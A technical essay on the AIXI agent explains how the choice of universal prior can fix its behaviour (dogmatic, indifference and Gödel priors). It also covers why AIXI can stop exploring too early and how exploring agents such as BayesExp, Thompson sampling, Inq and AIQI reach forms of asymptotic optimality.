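Consider an agent that could be in either of two environments. In both, one first action leads to heaven, where the agent is rewarded forever, and the other leads to hell, where it never receives any reward, but which action leads to heaven depends on the environment. The agent has no evidence before it acts and can't undo its choice afterwards. AIXI takes the action that leads to heaven in the environment with the higher prior weight, so it ends up in hell if the other environment is the true one. Every other policy also fails in at least one of the two environments, and Hutter argued that AIXI can't be blamed for failing at tasks no policy can solve. Sublinear regret becomes possible if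 the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

Hutter therefore looked for results that compare AIXI-like agents with what is achievable. He called a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every one of them. In 2002 he proved that if a class has a self-optimising policy, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising. Such policies exist for slot machines and for Markov decision processes without traps.

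The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's class contains both heaven-and-hell environments and so has no self-optimising policy. Legg and Veness nevertheless described AIXI as converging to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Hutter's theorem supports this only for an agent whose mixture is restricted to a suitable class. AIXI might avoid a useful action because its much wider mixture includes environments where that action leads to a trap, even if the true environment has no such trap.

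### A precise statement of the guarantee

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) states that AIXI maximises expected cumulative reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. The report adds that AIXI "does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment", but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior.

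AIXI is Bayes-optimal. This doesn't imply that it will do well in any particular environment, including the real world, that its performance will eventually approach the best possible, or that it would remain the best policy under a different universal prior.

Elsewhere, Genewein and colleagues write more loosely that AIXI's optimality "includes the set of all physically realizable environments". Given their precise statement, this can only mean that the average includes all such environments, not that AIXI is the best agent in each of them. They also say that AIXI has the data efficiency of Solomonoff induction, which makes the fewest prediction errors on average. That guarantee covers AIXI's predictions, not whether it chooses the actions from which it would learn most.

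In 2016 Leike concluded that every optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on a subjective choice of prior, and that AIXI was therefore a "relative" theory of intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the difficulty of proving objective guarantees to the range of environments, which is too wide for the usual simplifying assumptions.

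Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems that have to be useful in this one. Restricting the class of environments would require strong additional assumptions. A milder option is to choose a different universal Turing machine, which changes the weight of each environment but excludes none. Many researchers consider this choice irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice.

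## How much does AIXI's behaviour depend on the prior?

AIXI's prior depends on the universal Turing machine used to measure program length. A different machine gives every environment a different weight. A poor choice of machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, but it can determine everything an agent ever does.

### Why the machine matters little for prediction

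Any universal machine can imitate any other once it has read a translation program, called a compiler. Suppose machine V needs a 200-bit compiler to imitate machine U. Every program for U then also runs on V when the compiler is added to it, which makes the program 200 bits longer. V's Solomonoff prior therefore gives every string at least 2^(−200) times the probability that U's prior gives it.

If a program of ℓ bits on U generates a string, a predictor based on U makes at most ℓ mistakes on it. A predictor based on V makes at most ℓ + 200, however long the string is. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that this is why researchers usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every machine.

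The constant can still be large. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough machine can make the limit on errors arbitrarily high. For example, if V has no program shorter than 1,000 bits, a predictor based on V could get the first 1,000 symbols wrong without violating the guarantee. But the predictor receives the correct next symbol whatever it guessed, so wrong hypotheses keep losing weight and the mistakes eventually stop.

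In the two-lever example, one extra bit in the program for the favourable world was enough to stop AIXI from ever trying lever α. If that world is the true one, AIXI receives 0.5 less reward at every step. Leike and Hutter showed that much worse outcomes are possible, and concluded that AIXI can have no counterpart to the theorems showing that the choice of machine is harmless for prediction.

### The dogmatic prior

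Their constructions work because a universal prior has to give every environment in AIXI's class some weight, but the weight can be tiny. One can scale any universal mixture down to 1 per cent and put the other 99 per cent on a single environment of one's choice, and the result is still a universal mixture. This new mixture also corresponds to a choice of universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that some universal machines make the standard Solomonoff prior dogmatic.

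The dogmatic prior ties AIXI to an arbitrary policy π. Leike constructs it as follows:

1. Choose any deterministic policy π that a program can compute, an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε.
2. For every environment ν, construct a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent does what π would do. From the first departure onwards, the copy pays 0 forever.
3. Give the copies a total weight of 1 − ε and the original environments a total weight of ε.

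If ρ is the weighted average of the copies, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ

While the agent follows π, each environment and its copy assign the same probability to every percept. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the total weights at ε and 1 − ε, however long the history becomes. At any point in such a history, the agent has two options:

- If it keeps following π, the copies pay exactly what the originals pay. The value is V(π, ξ), the same as under the ordinary mixture.
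- If it departs from π, the copies pay nothing. The originals have a weight of ε and can't offer a value above 1, so the departure is worth at most ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε.

AIXI therefore does what π would do whenever V(π, ξ) is greater than ε.

Take ε = 0.01, and let π be the policy of always pulling lever β, which AIXI expects to keep giving a reward of 0.5 per pull. Suppose the ordinary mixture assigns probability close to 1 to lever α giving a reward of 1 per pull forever. Under the dogmatic prior, trying α is then worth about 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a fiftieth of the value of pulling β. A million pulls of β don't change this comparison, because none of them distinguishes the copies from the originals. If α would in fact give 1 per pull, the agent has by then missed out on 500,000 in reward.

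On-policy value convergence still holds here: the agent is right about β and wrong only about α, which it never tries.

In this case, AIXI can abandon π only if it comes to expect a value of 0.01 or less from it. A commenter in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that breaking the habit by withholding reward may be impossible in practice if ε is small enough, because stray events such as cosmic rays could occasionally trigger a reward.

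A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a very poor policy. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing, but with the matching dogmatic prior AIXI adopts this policy and keeps to it. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI pulling any lever of a slot machine that sometimes pays.

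A small enough ε also makes AIXI copy π for any fixed number of steps in every environment. Only finitely many histories are possible in that time, and π has a positive expected value after each, so some ε lies below all these values. If those steps cover the effective horizon, AIXI's value is nearly the same as π's in every environment.

### The indifference prior

If an agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning that rewards after step m have no weight, the indifference prior makes every action equally good.

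Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine treats the first m bits of each program as a scrambling string and runs the rest on the original machine. It flips each action whose corresponding bit in the scrambling string is 1, then passes the result to the original machine. With a lifetime of three steps and the string 011, the actions 101 arrive as 110.

All eight scrambling strings have the same weight, so the original machine receives each of the eight possible action sequences with equal weight, whatever three actions the agent takes. The agent's choices have no effect on the expected rewards, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The proof extends to any finite number of actions.

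This construction is more fragile than the dogmatic prior. The scrambling string has to be as long as the agent's lifetime, so the result no longer holds if the lifetime increases and the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine unnatural, because it has no program of m bits or fewer.

### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a prior that leaves AIXItl with no program to run. AIXItl is the computable substitute for AIXI, and it runs only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their value.

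The proofs have to come from some formal system. Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such a system, if it is free of contradictions, cannot prove that it is. The construction turns this limit against AIXItl:

1. Write a program q that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this.
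2. Modify the universal machine so that at step k it first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, the machine outputs a value estimate of 2, which is too high because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise it works as before.
3. A proof that some program never overestimates would now also prove that q never halts. Peano arithmetic contains no such proof, so no program qualifies.

More computing time, longer programs and longer proofs don't help. Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent would defeat this particular machine, but Leike notes that the same construction works against any formal system that can't prove its own consistency.

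Because q never halts, the modified machine gives the same outputs as the original. AIXI's prior and behaviour are therefore unchanged, and only AIXItl fails. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and prefers a simpler substitute, which runs a procedure whose results converge to nearly optimal AIXI behaviour and stops it when the computing time runs out.

### Intelligence relative to a machine

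The dogmatic prior also undermines Legg–Hutter intelligence. AIXI has the highest score if it and the measure use the same prior, but Leike and Hutter proved three results about what happens when they don't:

- Some versions of AIXI score almost as low as possible. The minimum belongs to an agent that tries to collect as little reward as it can, and some computable policies come arbitrarily close to it. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of them.
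- Any given version of AIXI scores close to 0 on some version of the measure. Take a heaven-and-hell environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
- Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within any chosen margin of the maximum on some version of the measure. The version that uses the policy's own dogmatic prior has this property, because the best agent by that measure behaves almost exactly like the policy.

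Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, a view they also attribute to a 2014 paper by Peter Sunehag and Hutter. An agent can be called the most intelligent possible only relative to the machine that defines the weights, and the same agent might be among the worst relative to another machine. Leike and Hutter called this measure of intelligence "entirely subjective", though they allowed that AIXI might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

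### Can a natural machine exclude bad priors?

One could reply that nobody would choose such a machine by accident. One participant in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* suggested picking an ordinary programming language, such as C++, without building in anything strange. Others also suspected that only a purpose-built language would cause trouble, but nobody in the discussion could prove it.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines they constructed shouldn't count as natural, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2005, Hutter suggested that a natural machine should have a short compiler on an agreed reference machine, so that it can't contain a complicated hidden bias. Leike considers also requiring the reference machine to have a short compiler on the new one. His upper bounds on the length of this reverse compiler are as follows, with a lifetime of 1,000 steps for the indifference prior and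 ε = 0.01 for the dogmatic one.

| Prior | Extra bits needed to run the reference machine's programs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 1,000 | Every policy is optimal |
| Dogmatic | 7 | AIXI follows the chosen policy |
| Gödel | 0 | AIXItl has no verified program |

The reverse requirement would exclude the indifference machine, but not the other two. The dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits because it still gives the ordinary mixture a weight ε of 0.01, which is more than 2^(−7). As a predictor, its limit on mistakes would be at most seven higher than the reference machine's. Lowering ε to one in a billion makes the agent far harder to dislodge from its policy, but raises the number of extra bits to only 30.

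If the chosen policy is simple, Hutter's original demand doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine either. The compiler only has to describe the reference machine, the policy and ε, and "always take the same action" has a very short description. Leike instead objects that both demands only move the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

Markus Müller tried in 2010 to do without a reference machine. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a higher probability of moving to machines that need only a short compiler. If the long-run share of time spent on each machine stabilised, the shares would give a natural ranking, with the machines that many others can easily imitate ranked highest. But Müller proved that no stable set of shares exists, and he suspected that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would fail too.

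Another idea is to average over all machines instead of choosing one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a simplicity-weighted prior over priors, hoping that a little evidence would favour the sensible ones. Young's version, which is for prediction, gives every universal machine a weight and updates the weights on a collection of separate strings, much as a language model learns from a collection of documents. If the process that generated the strings has a weight of 1/1,024, the predictor's total excess error stays below 10 bits however many strings it sees, so its average excess error per string shrinks towards zero.

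Young also proved that such averages form the same class as ordinary Solomonoff priors. Averaging over machines therefore gives the prior of another machine, and the result depends on the weights given to the machines just as an ordinary prior depends on the choice of machine. Young sees this as a partial answer to Hutter's search for natural machines, because if some machines are better suited to induction than others, one can't find them by weighting them all arbitrarily. The guarantee also covers only prediction. An agent that starts with a heavy weight on dogmatic machines may never take the actions that would reduce that weight.

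### Can data correct a bad prior?

Another participant in the discussion proposed a "pure learning" phase, in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many different actions before it starts choosing its own.

Forcing an action works well against the dogmatic prior as described above. Suppose the operator makes the agent pull α once, and the agent receives a reward of 1. Every punishing copy had predicted a reward of 0 with certainty, so the copies, which held 99 per cent of the original prior, all fall to a weight of zero. The agent is left with the ordinary mixture ξ, updated on what it has seen.

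But the remedy fails if we make a small change to the prior, so that the copies punish departures only after the first million steps. If the learning phase ends before then, the agent cannot use it to tell the copies from the originals, and it becomes dogmatic at step 1,000,001. The extra condition lengthens the program only slightly, because a million has a short description.

A critic of the proposal made a similar point with an environment that looks exactly like our universe, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No reasonable learning phase would test this. The proposer conceded that a ridiculous prior would take "ridiculously long" to correct, and that some priors are therefore better than others.

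Leike explains that a Bayesian agent can come to act almost optimally if it learns from the history of another policy that explores enough. This suggests letting an exploring policy run until AIXI's value is close to the best possible value, then handing control to AIXI. However, checking whether AIXI's value is close enough requires already knowing the true environment.

### Does every agent face the same problem?

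Several participants in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* objected that any intelligent agent needs some prior and could be given a bad one. One thought the dogmatic agent was behaving correctly, because it makes sense not to depart if departing is 99 per cent likely to lead to permanent misery.

Dogmatic priors are not a problem only for AIXI. Leike notes that they can trap any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include environments with irreversible mistakes. The known exceptions are the narrower classes of environments covered by Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies, such as finite Markov decision processes without traps. Even in these classes, the effective horizon must keep growing, so that the limited number of steps needed for exploration becomes a negligible part of it. With a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent.

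Making the agent ignore small probabilities would not repair it either. That might help against Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision. But the dogmatic prior makes punishment likely and assigns a small probability to improvement.

The participants also disagreed about whether a "correct" prior exists. One argued that priors are unavoidably subjective, and that a prior is better the more probability it assigns to the actual universe. Another wanted a better prior than a merely universal one, because the right amount of caution depends on the prior. Suppose an experiment would distinguish between two theories of physics but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, so a rule that ignored the prior couldn't give the right answer.

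Priors are unavoidable, but that doesn't restore AIXI's claim to be an objective standard. A universal prior was attractive because any sensible starting point seemed to lead to the same conclusions after enough evidence. This is broadly true for a predictor, but for an agent, two starting points that differ by seven bits can lead to different behaviour forever.

Hutter has accepted the result but still uses AIXI as a benchmark. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2025, describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because it considers an extremely general class of environments. The paper also acknowledges that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and recommends making the agent explore more than its prior would lead it to.

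## Why does AIXI stop exploring, and what changes when exploration is added?

AIXI can stop exploring too early even without a dogmatic prior. Under every universal prior, there are environments in which it settles on a policy that seems good enough, stops testing the alternatives and misses a later improvement. Agents that explore more than is optimal under their prior can avoid this, but their expected reward under that prior is lower than AIXI's.

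### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best achievable value in every environment of a class. To make this precise, let μ be the true environment and π the agent's policy. After each history, the gap is

gₜ = (highest value of any policy in μ) − V(π, μ)

The history must be one that π itself produced in μ. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality, and Leike also considers a version in mean.

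| Kind | What must approach zero |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap |
| Weak | The average of the gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 |

Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly asymptotically optimal because its mistakes become increasingly rare. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal because its value is at least 0.1 below the optimal value at each of those steps.

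Suppose an agent starts a run of ten pulls on the bad lever with probability 1/t at each step t. The chance that it is in the middle of a run shrinks towards zero, so it is asymptotically optimal in mean. But it will start infinitely many runs, and the gap is about 0.6 just after each one begins, so it isn't strongly optimal either. Strong optimality implies the other two kinds, but neither of those implies the other.

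All three requirements are modest. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a 2020 paper, points out that they only require an agent to do as well as it still can from its current position, whereas sublinear regret requires it to do as well as it could have done from the start. An agent stuck in a trap therefore meets them. They also set no deadline, so they allow any finite number of wasted steps.

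AIXI can fail all three even in the two-lever example, where β always pays 0.5 and α pays 1 in world A and 0 in world B. If world A has a weight of 0.05, AIXI never tries α, so the gap in world A stays at 0.5 forever. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes that Bayesian agents can fail in this way even when the class is finite, every environment in it is deterministic and every weight is positive. Laurent Orseau's theorem shows that, in the class of all computable environments, no choice of weights would prevent this failure.

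### The "good enough" result

In 2010, Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The proof, as Leike presents it, starts with an environment μ that has two actions. Action β always gives a reward of 1/2. Action α starts an excursion that gives no reward and eventually leads back to the starting point. An excursion that starts at step t lasts until all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight is used up. With a discount factor of 0.9, an excursion lasts 44 steps if it starts at step 100 and 88 steps if it starts at step 10,000.

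1. Suppose that AIXI took α infinitely often in μ. Each time, its true value would be at most 1/t, which approaches zero.
2. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own value approaches the true value. At late excursions, the estimate would therefore also be close to zero.
3. But μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its initial weight w(μ). Always taking β is worth 1/2 in μ, and therefore at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture.
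4. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture, so its estimate can't fall below w(μ)/2. This contradicts step 2, so AIXI takes α only finitely often.

Let t₀ be a step after which AIXI never takes α again. Let ν be an environment that is identical to μ up to t₀, after which α always gives reward 1. A program for ν can be built from the program for μ and the number t₀, so ν is computable. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ because it never takes the action that would reveal the difference. It therefore keeps receiving reward 1/2 when it could receive 1, a gap of 1/2 at every step after t₀.

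AIXI considers ν possible, along with similar environments for every other date of change, but their weights have a finite sum. Suppose the hypothesis that α improves at step k has a weight of 1/(2k(k+1)), which leaves 1/2 for the hypothesis that it never improves. If the agent tests α at step 100 and finds no change, all later dates together have a probability of about 1 per cent. Waiting doesn't raise this figure, since β gives the same reward whether or not α has improved. Another test would give up nearly all of a value of 0.5 for a 1 per cent chance of doubling it, so the agent never tests α again.

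Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, because an agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible, and so it keeps the biases of its prior.

### How readers misread the self-optimising theorem

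Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies can seem to contradict Orseau's. In the discounted form that Leike gives, it rests on an inequality that holds after every history h, for any policy π′:

w(μ | h) · (AIXI's gap in μ) ≤ Σ(ν) w(ν | h) · (gap of π′ in ν)

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after the history h. The inequality holds because AIXI has the highest average value across the environments, and therefore the smallest average gap. If some sequence of policies makes the right-hand side approach zero, the left-hand side does too. The weight of the true environment stays away from zero, so AIXI's gap in that environment must also approach zero.

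The theorem concerns the histories that a particular policy π generates in μ. An asymptotically optimal policy usually closes the gap only on histories that it has generated itself, so the theorem implies that AIXI would act almost optimally after reading that policy's history. It implies nothing about AIXI's behaviour on its own history, which may contain too little exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that AIXI is asymptotically optimal whenever some policy is.

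In world A, for example, AIXI would pull α forever if it took over from an agent that had already tried α once, but when it acts from the start with w = 0.05, it pulls β forever. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's 2005 book wasn't very explicit about where the histories came from. Lattimore and Hutter draw the same distinction, defining a self-optimising policy as one whose gap vanishes on every infinite history, a much stronger property than strong asymptotic optimality.

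### The limits of deterministic agents

An asymptotically optimal agent can never permanently stop exploring, because the environment might change afterwards. Occasionally exploring for a single step isn't enough, because a reward might lie at the end of a long sequence of unrewarded actions. Leike therefore concludes that the agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

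Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, which always takes the same action after the same history, can be strongly optimal in every environment. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each run puts its value far below the optimal value. One can then construct a second environment in which "down" starts to give a reward of 1, but only after such a run. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run of three is long enough. The policy never finds this reward, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value.

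They also proved two limits on weak asymptotic optimality:

- No computable deterministic policy achieves it. An environment can contain a copy of the policy's program and pay 1 only when the agent does something else.
- If step k has a discount weight of 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy achieves it, computable or not. At step t, half of the remaining weight then lies beyond step 2t. Exploring that far takes as long as the agent's whole life so far, which spoils the average.

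An agent can get around the limit on strong optimality by choosing at random when to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t. It then explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps and less and less often after that, but it never stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter used bursts of random exploration to build a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for deterministic computable environments and geometric discounting. The agent keeps a fixed list of environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At time step t, with probability 1/t, it instead starts a burst of about log t random actions. Eventually, a burst follows the best policy for the whole effective horizon, which exposes any important error in the agent's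 current hypothesis. Lattimore and Hutter expected adding similar exploration to AIXI to work too.

### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore made such an addition in 2013. His agent, BayesExp, alternates between AIXI and a policy that seeks only information. It measures information by how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the true environment to fall. The algorithm uses a threshold εₜ that slowly decreases to zero:

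1. Calculate the most information that any policy could be expected to gain within the effective horizon.
2. If this exceeds εₜ, follow the most informative policy for the whole effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one action as AIXI would, then return to step 1.

BayesExp seeks information rather than surprise, so it stops exploring a coin once further tosses would no longer help it tell environments apart. An agent that sought only unpredictable percepts could watch coin tosses forever.

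BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. It explores thoroughly enough to learn to predict the results even of actions it would never take for reward.

### Thompson sampling and optimism

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, needs no separate exploration phase. Leike's version for general environments repeats two steps:

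1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

Unlike AIXI, Thompson sampling commits to one hypothesis at a time, so even an unlikely environment eventually gets its turn.

Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in all computable environments, whatever the discount function. Intuitively, some of the environments the agent might draw have a best policy that also works well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict too much reward, and they lose weight when the agent acts on them and receives less. Environments that predict too little reward are harder to rule out, because the agent may never see anything that contradicts them. But whenever it draws a better hypothesis instead, it receives more reward than they predicted,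 and they lose weight. When rewards involve chance, bad luck can obscure this evidence, so Leike's full proof uses a different, statistical argument.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each sample for a whole horizon. Leike gives an example in which action β always gives a reward of 1/2, while taking action α twice in a row might lead to something better from some unknown time on. The agent can never rule out that this time is still to come, so it keeps trying. After each first α, the best action is to turn back, but the agent takes α again. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's thesis proves only that it is asymptotically optimal in mean and does not settle whether it is weakly so.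 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour.

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the history, however low its weight. It either gets the reward that the hypothesis predicts or learns that the hypothesis is false. In a finite class of deterministic environments, each shortfall in reward rules out at least one candidate, so there can be only finitely many shortfalls. This argument no longer works with infinitely many candidates, because a more favourable one may always remain.

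### Inq

Until 2019, nobody knew whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues then proved that their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is a plan for the next m steps that maximises the expected information gain. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

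min{1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq considers expeditions that it could have started at earlier steps as well as new ones, because otherwise it could never complete one. With the remaining probability, it acts as AIXI would.

Unlike BayesExp and Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to several steps in advance. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition at random three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36. This seemingly inefficient method makes strong optimality possible. If Inq had to finish every long expedition it started, its value would repeatedly drop sharply. Because it can stop at any step, its value falls only in proportion to the small chance that it will continue.

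The proof relies on Inq having only a finite amount of information to gain. Its prior favours simple environments slightly more than AIXI's does, which makes its initial uncertainty finite. The expected gain from every expedition therefore approaches zero, and so does the total probability of exploring. But the gain from an expedition can approach zero only if all environments that still have substantial weight come to predict the same results for it. Because the true environment keeps a positive weight, Inq's predictions must become accurate for every possible plan of a given length. Inq can then identify the best actions, and it almost always takes them because it rarely explores.

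### AIQI

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI predicts the return of each action, meaning the discounted reward over the next H steps, and acts on these predictions. It explores much more crudely, by taking a random action with a fixed probability τ at every step.

The agent learns an action's return only H steps later, so it uses N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H. Each predicts once every N steps, by which time the agent knows the return from that predictor's previous turn. Every predictor is a Bayesian mixture, as in AIXI, but over hypotheses about returns instead of environments. The agent also rounds returns down to one of M levels.

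Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can come within any chosen margin ε of strong asymptotic optimality. With probability 1, the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually stays below any number greater than ε. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this in every computable environment if ε is below 1/4.

For a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem's conditions allow a random action once in 1,000 steps, with H = 66, N = 104 and M = 1,000. With these random actions, the agent never stops testing any sequence of actions, so its predictions remain reliable for sequences it rarely takes. The margin can't be zero because AIQI keeps making random mistakes after it has nothing left to learn.

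The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of how long this takes. With two possible actions and the settings above, the bound in the proof takes effect only once the prediction error falls below about 10^(−129). The guarantee also requires a grain of truth, which is a problem because the process that generates AIQI's returns depends on AIQI itself. AIXI doesn't have this problem in a computable environment, because its hypotheses are only about the environment.

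AIQI also loses AIXI's ability to learn from someone else's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, each episode lasts H steps and pays only at the end. With three steps and suitable settings, the rewards are:

- 1 if the agent takes action 1 at all three steps
- 0 if it starts with action 1 but then does something else
- 0.3 if it starts with any other action

AIQI values an action by the rewards that followed it in the history, which may be very different from what the action could achieve with better choices afterwards. Suppose the history comes from a policy that often starts with action 1 but completes the sequence of three 1s only 15 per cent of the time. Starting with action 1 then brings an average reward of 0.15, so AIQI starts with something else and collects 0.3. AIXI would learn the rule behind the rewards and take action 1 three times.

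The experiments with AIQI-CTW, the computable version, don't test the theorem directly. Kim and Lee set N equal to H, without the extra steps that the proof requires, and used only 9 or 13 levels of return. The agent acted almost entirely at random at first, and the rate of random actions fell to 1 per cent after about 46,000 steps. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. On the three test problems, it therefore earned more reward for a given computing time, but not necessarily for a given amount of experience.

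### How behaviour changes

The two-lever example shows how differently these agents act. In the table, world A has a weight of 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Agent | When it first pulls α |
|---|---|
| AIXI | Never |
| BayesExp, with εₜ = 1/√t | Between steps 13 and 25 |
| Thompson sampling | At the 20th sample, on average |
| Optimistic agent | At the first step |
| Inq, with η = 1 | Within about 5 steps, on average |
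| AIQI, with τ = 0.001 | Within about 2,000 steps, on average |

For BayesExp, pulling α is worth about 0.29 bits of information, because it reveals which world is true. The threshold falls below this value at step 13, and the agent then explores for 13 steps. For Inq, the same information gives at least a 20 per cent chance of pulling α at each step. AIQI has no hypotheses about worlds, so it has no weight for world A. If it initially prefers β, it still pulls α at random about once in 2,000 steps.

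An agent using Thompson sampling draws world A with probability 0.05 each time. When it draws world B, it pulls β and learns nothing, so the probability is still 0.05 at the next draw. If each sample lasts 44 steps, the agent pulls β for about 840 steps, on average, before it tries α. It will almost certainly try α eventually, and from the next sample on it knows which lever is better.

### What exploration costs

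The agent gives up some reward to gain this knowledge. The following values again assume that each sample lasts 44 steps, and that in world B the agent keeps pulling α until the sample ends.

| | AIXI | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Initial value in world A | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Initial value in world B | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Average under the prior | 0.5 | 0.478 |
| Eventual value in world A | 0.5 | 1 |
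| Eventual value in world B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Thompson sampling eventually does at least as well as AIXI in both worlds, and twice as well in world A. But under the prior, its expected value at the start is lower than AIXI's, because world B is 19 times as likely as world A and most of the gain in world A comes too late to add much to that value.

Leike gives an example in which exploring loses far more reward. Suppose a slot machine has 101 levers. The first always pays 0.99. One of the other hundred always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and the agent considers all hundred equally likely to be the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIXI pulls the first lever forever, since it could gain at most 0.01 per step by searching. Thompson sampling always acts on a hypothesis in which some particular lever pays 1, so it never pulls the first lever. It tries about 50 levers on average before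 it finds the best one.

If we count one pull per lever, Thompson sampling loses about 50 units of reward during its search, while AIXI loses only 1 in its first 100 steps. But AIXI keeps losing 0.01 per step, so its total loss exceeds Thompson sampling's after about 5,000 steps. Asymptotic optimality depends only on such distant rewards, which have practically no influence on AIXI's initial choice at this discount factor.

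The two criteria therefore conflict. A Bayes-optimal agent may fail permanently in environments with a low weight if this improves the average. Asymptotic optimality rules out permanent failure in any environment in the class, but ignores losses over any finite period. Orseau's theorem implies that no policy can satisfy both criteria in the class of all computable environments, although this is possible in some narrower classes.

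How much reward an agent gives up by exploring depends on the prior. AIXI's mixture ξ is a member of its own class of environments, so a prior can give ξ nearly all the weight. Thompson sampling then draws ξ nearly every time and acts as AIXI would, and Leike shows that its expected reward can be made arbitrarily close to AIXI's. Kim and Lee also proved that any agent that comes within ε of strong asymptotic optimality eventually comes within ε of the best value in the mixture, judged from its current history onwards. By AIXI's own criterion, such an agent therefore gives up reward mainly while it is still learning.

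## What does exploration cost when mistakes cannot be undone?

In an environment with traps, an agent that keeps exploring can lose far more than the reward it gives up while learning. Suppose that in the two-lever example, a single pull of α in world B means a reward of 0 forever. In world A, α always gives 1 and β gives 0.5. World A has a weight of 0.05, but world B is the true one.

AIXI never pulls α here, because the weight of world A is below the threshold of 1/2. A Thompson sampling agent learns nothing from pulling β, so each time it samples, it has a 0.05 probability of drawing world A and then pulling α. The chance of pulling α within 50 samples is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the agent continues.

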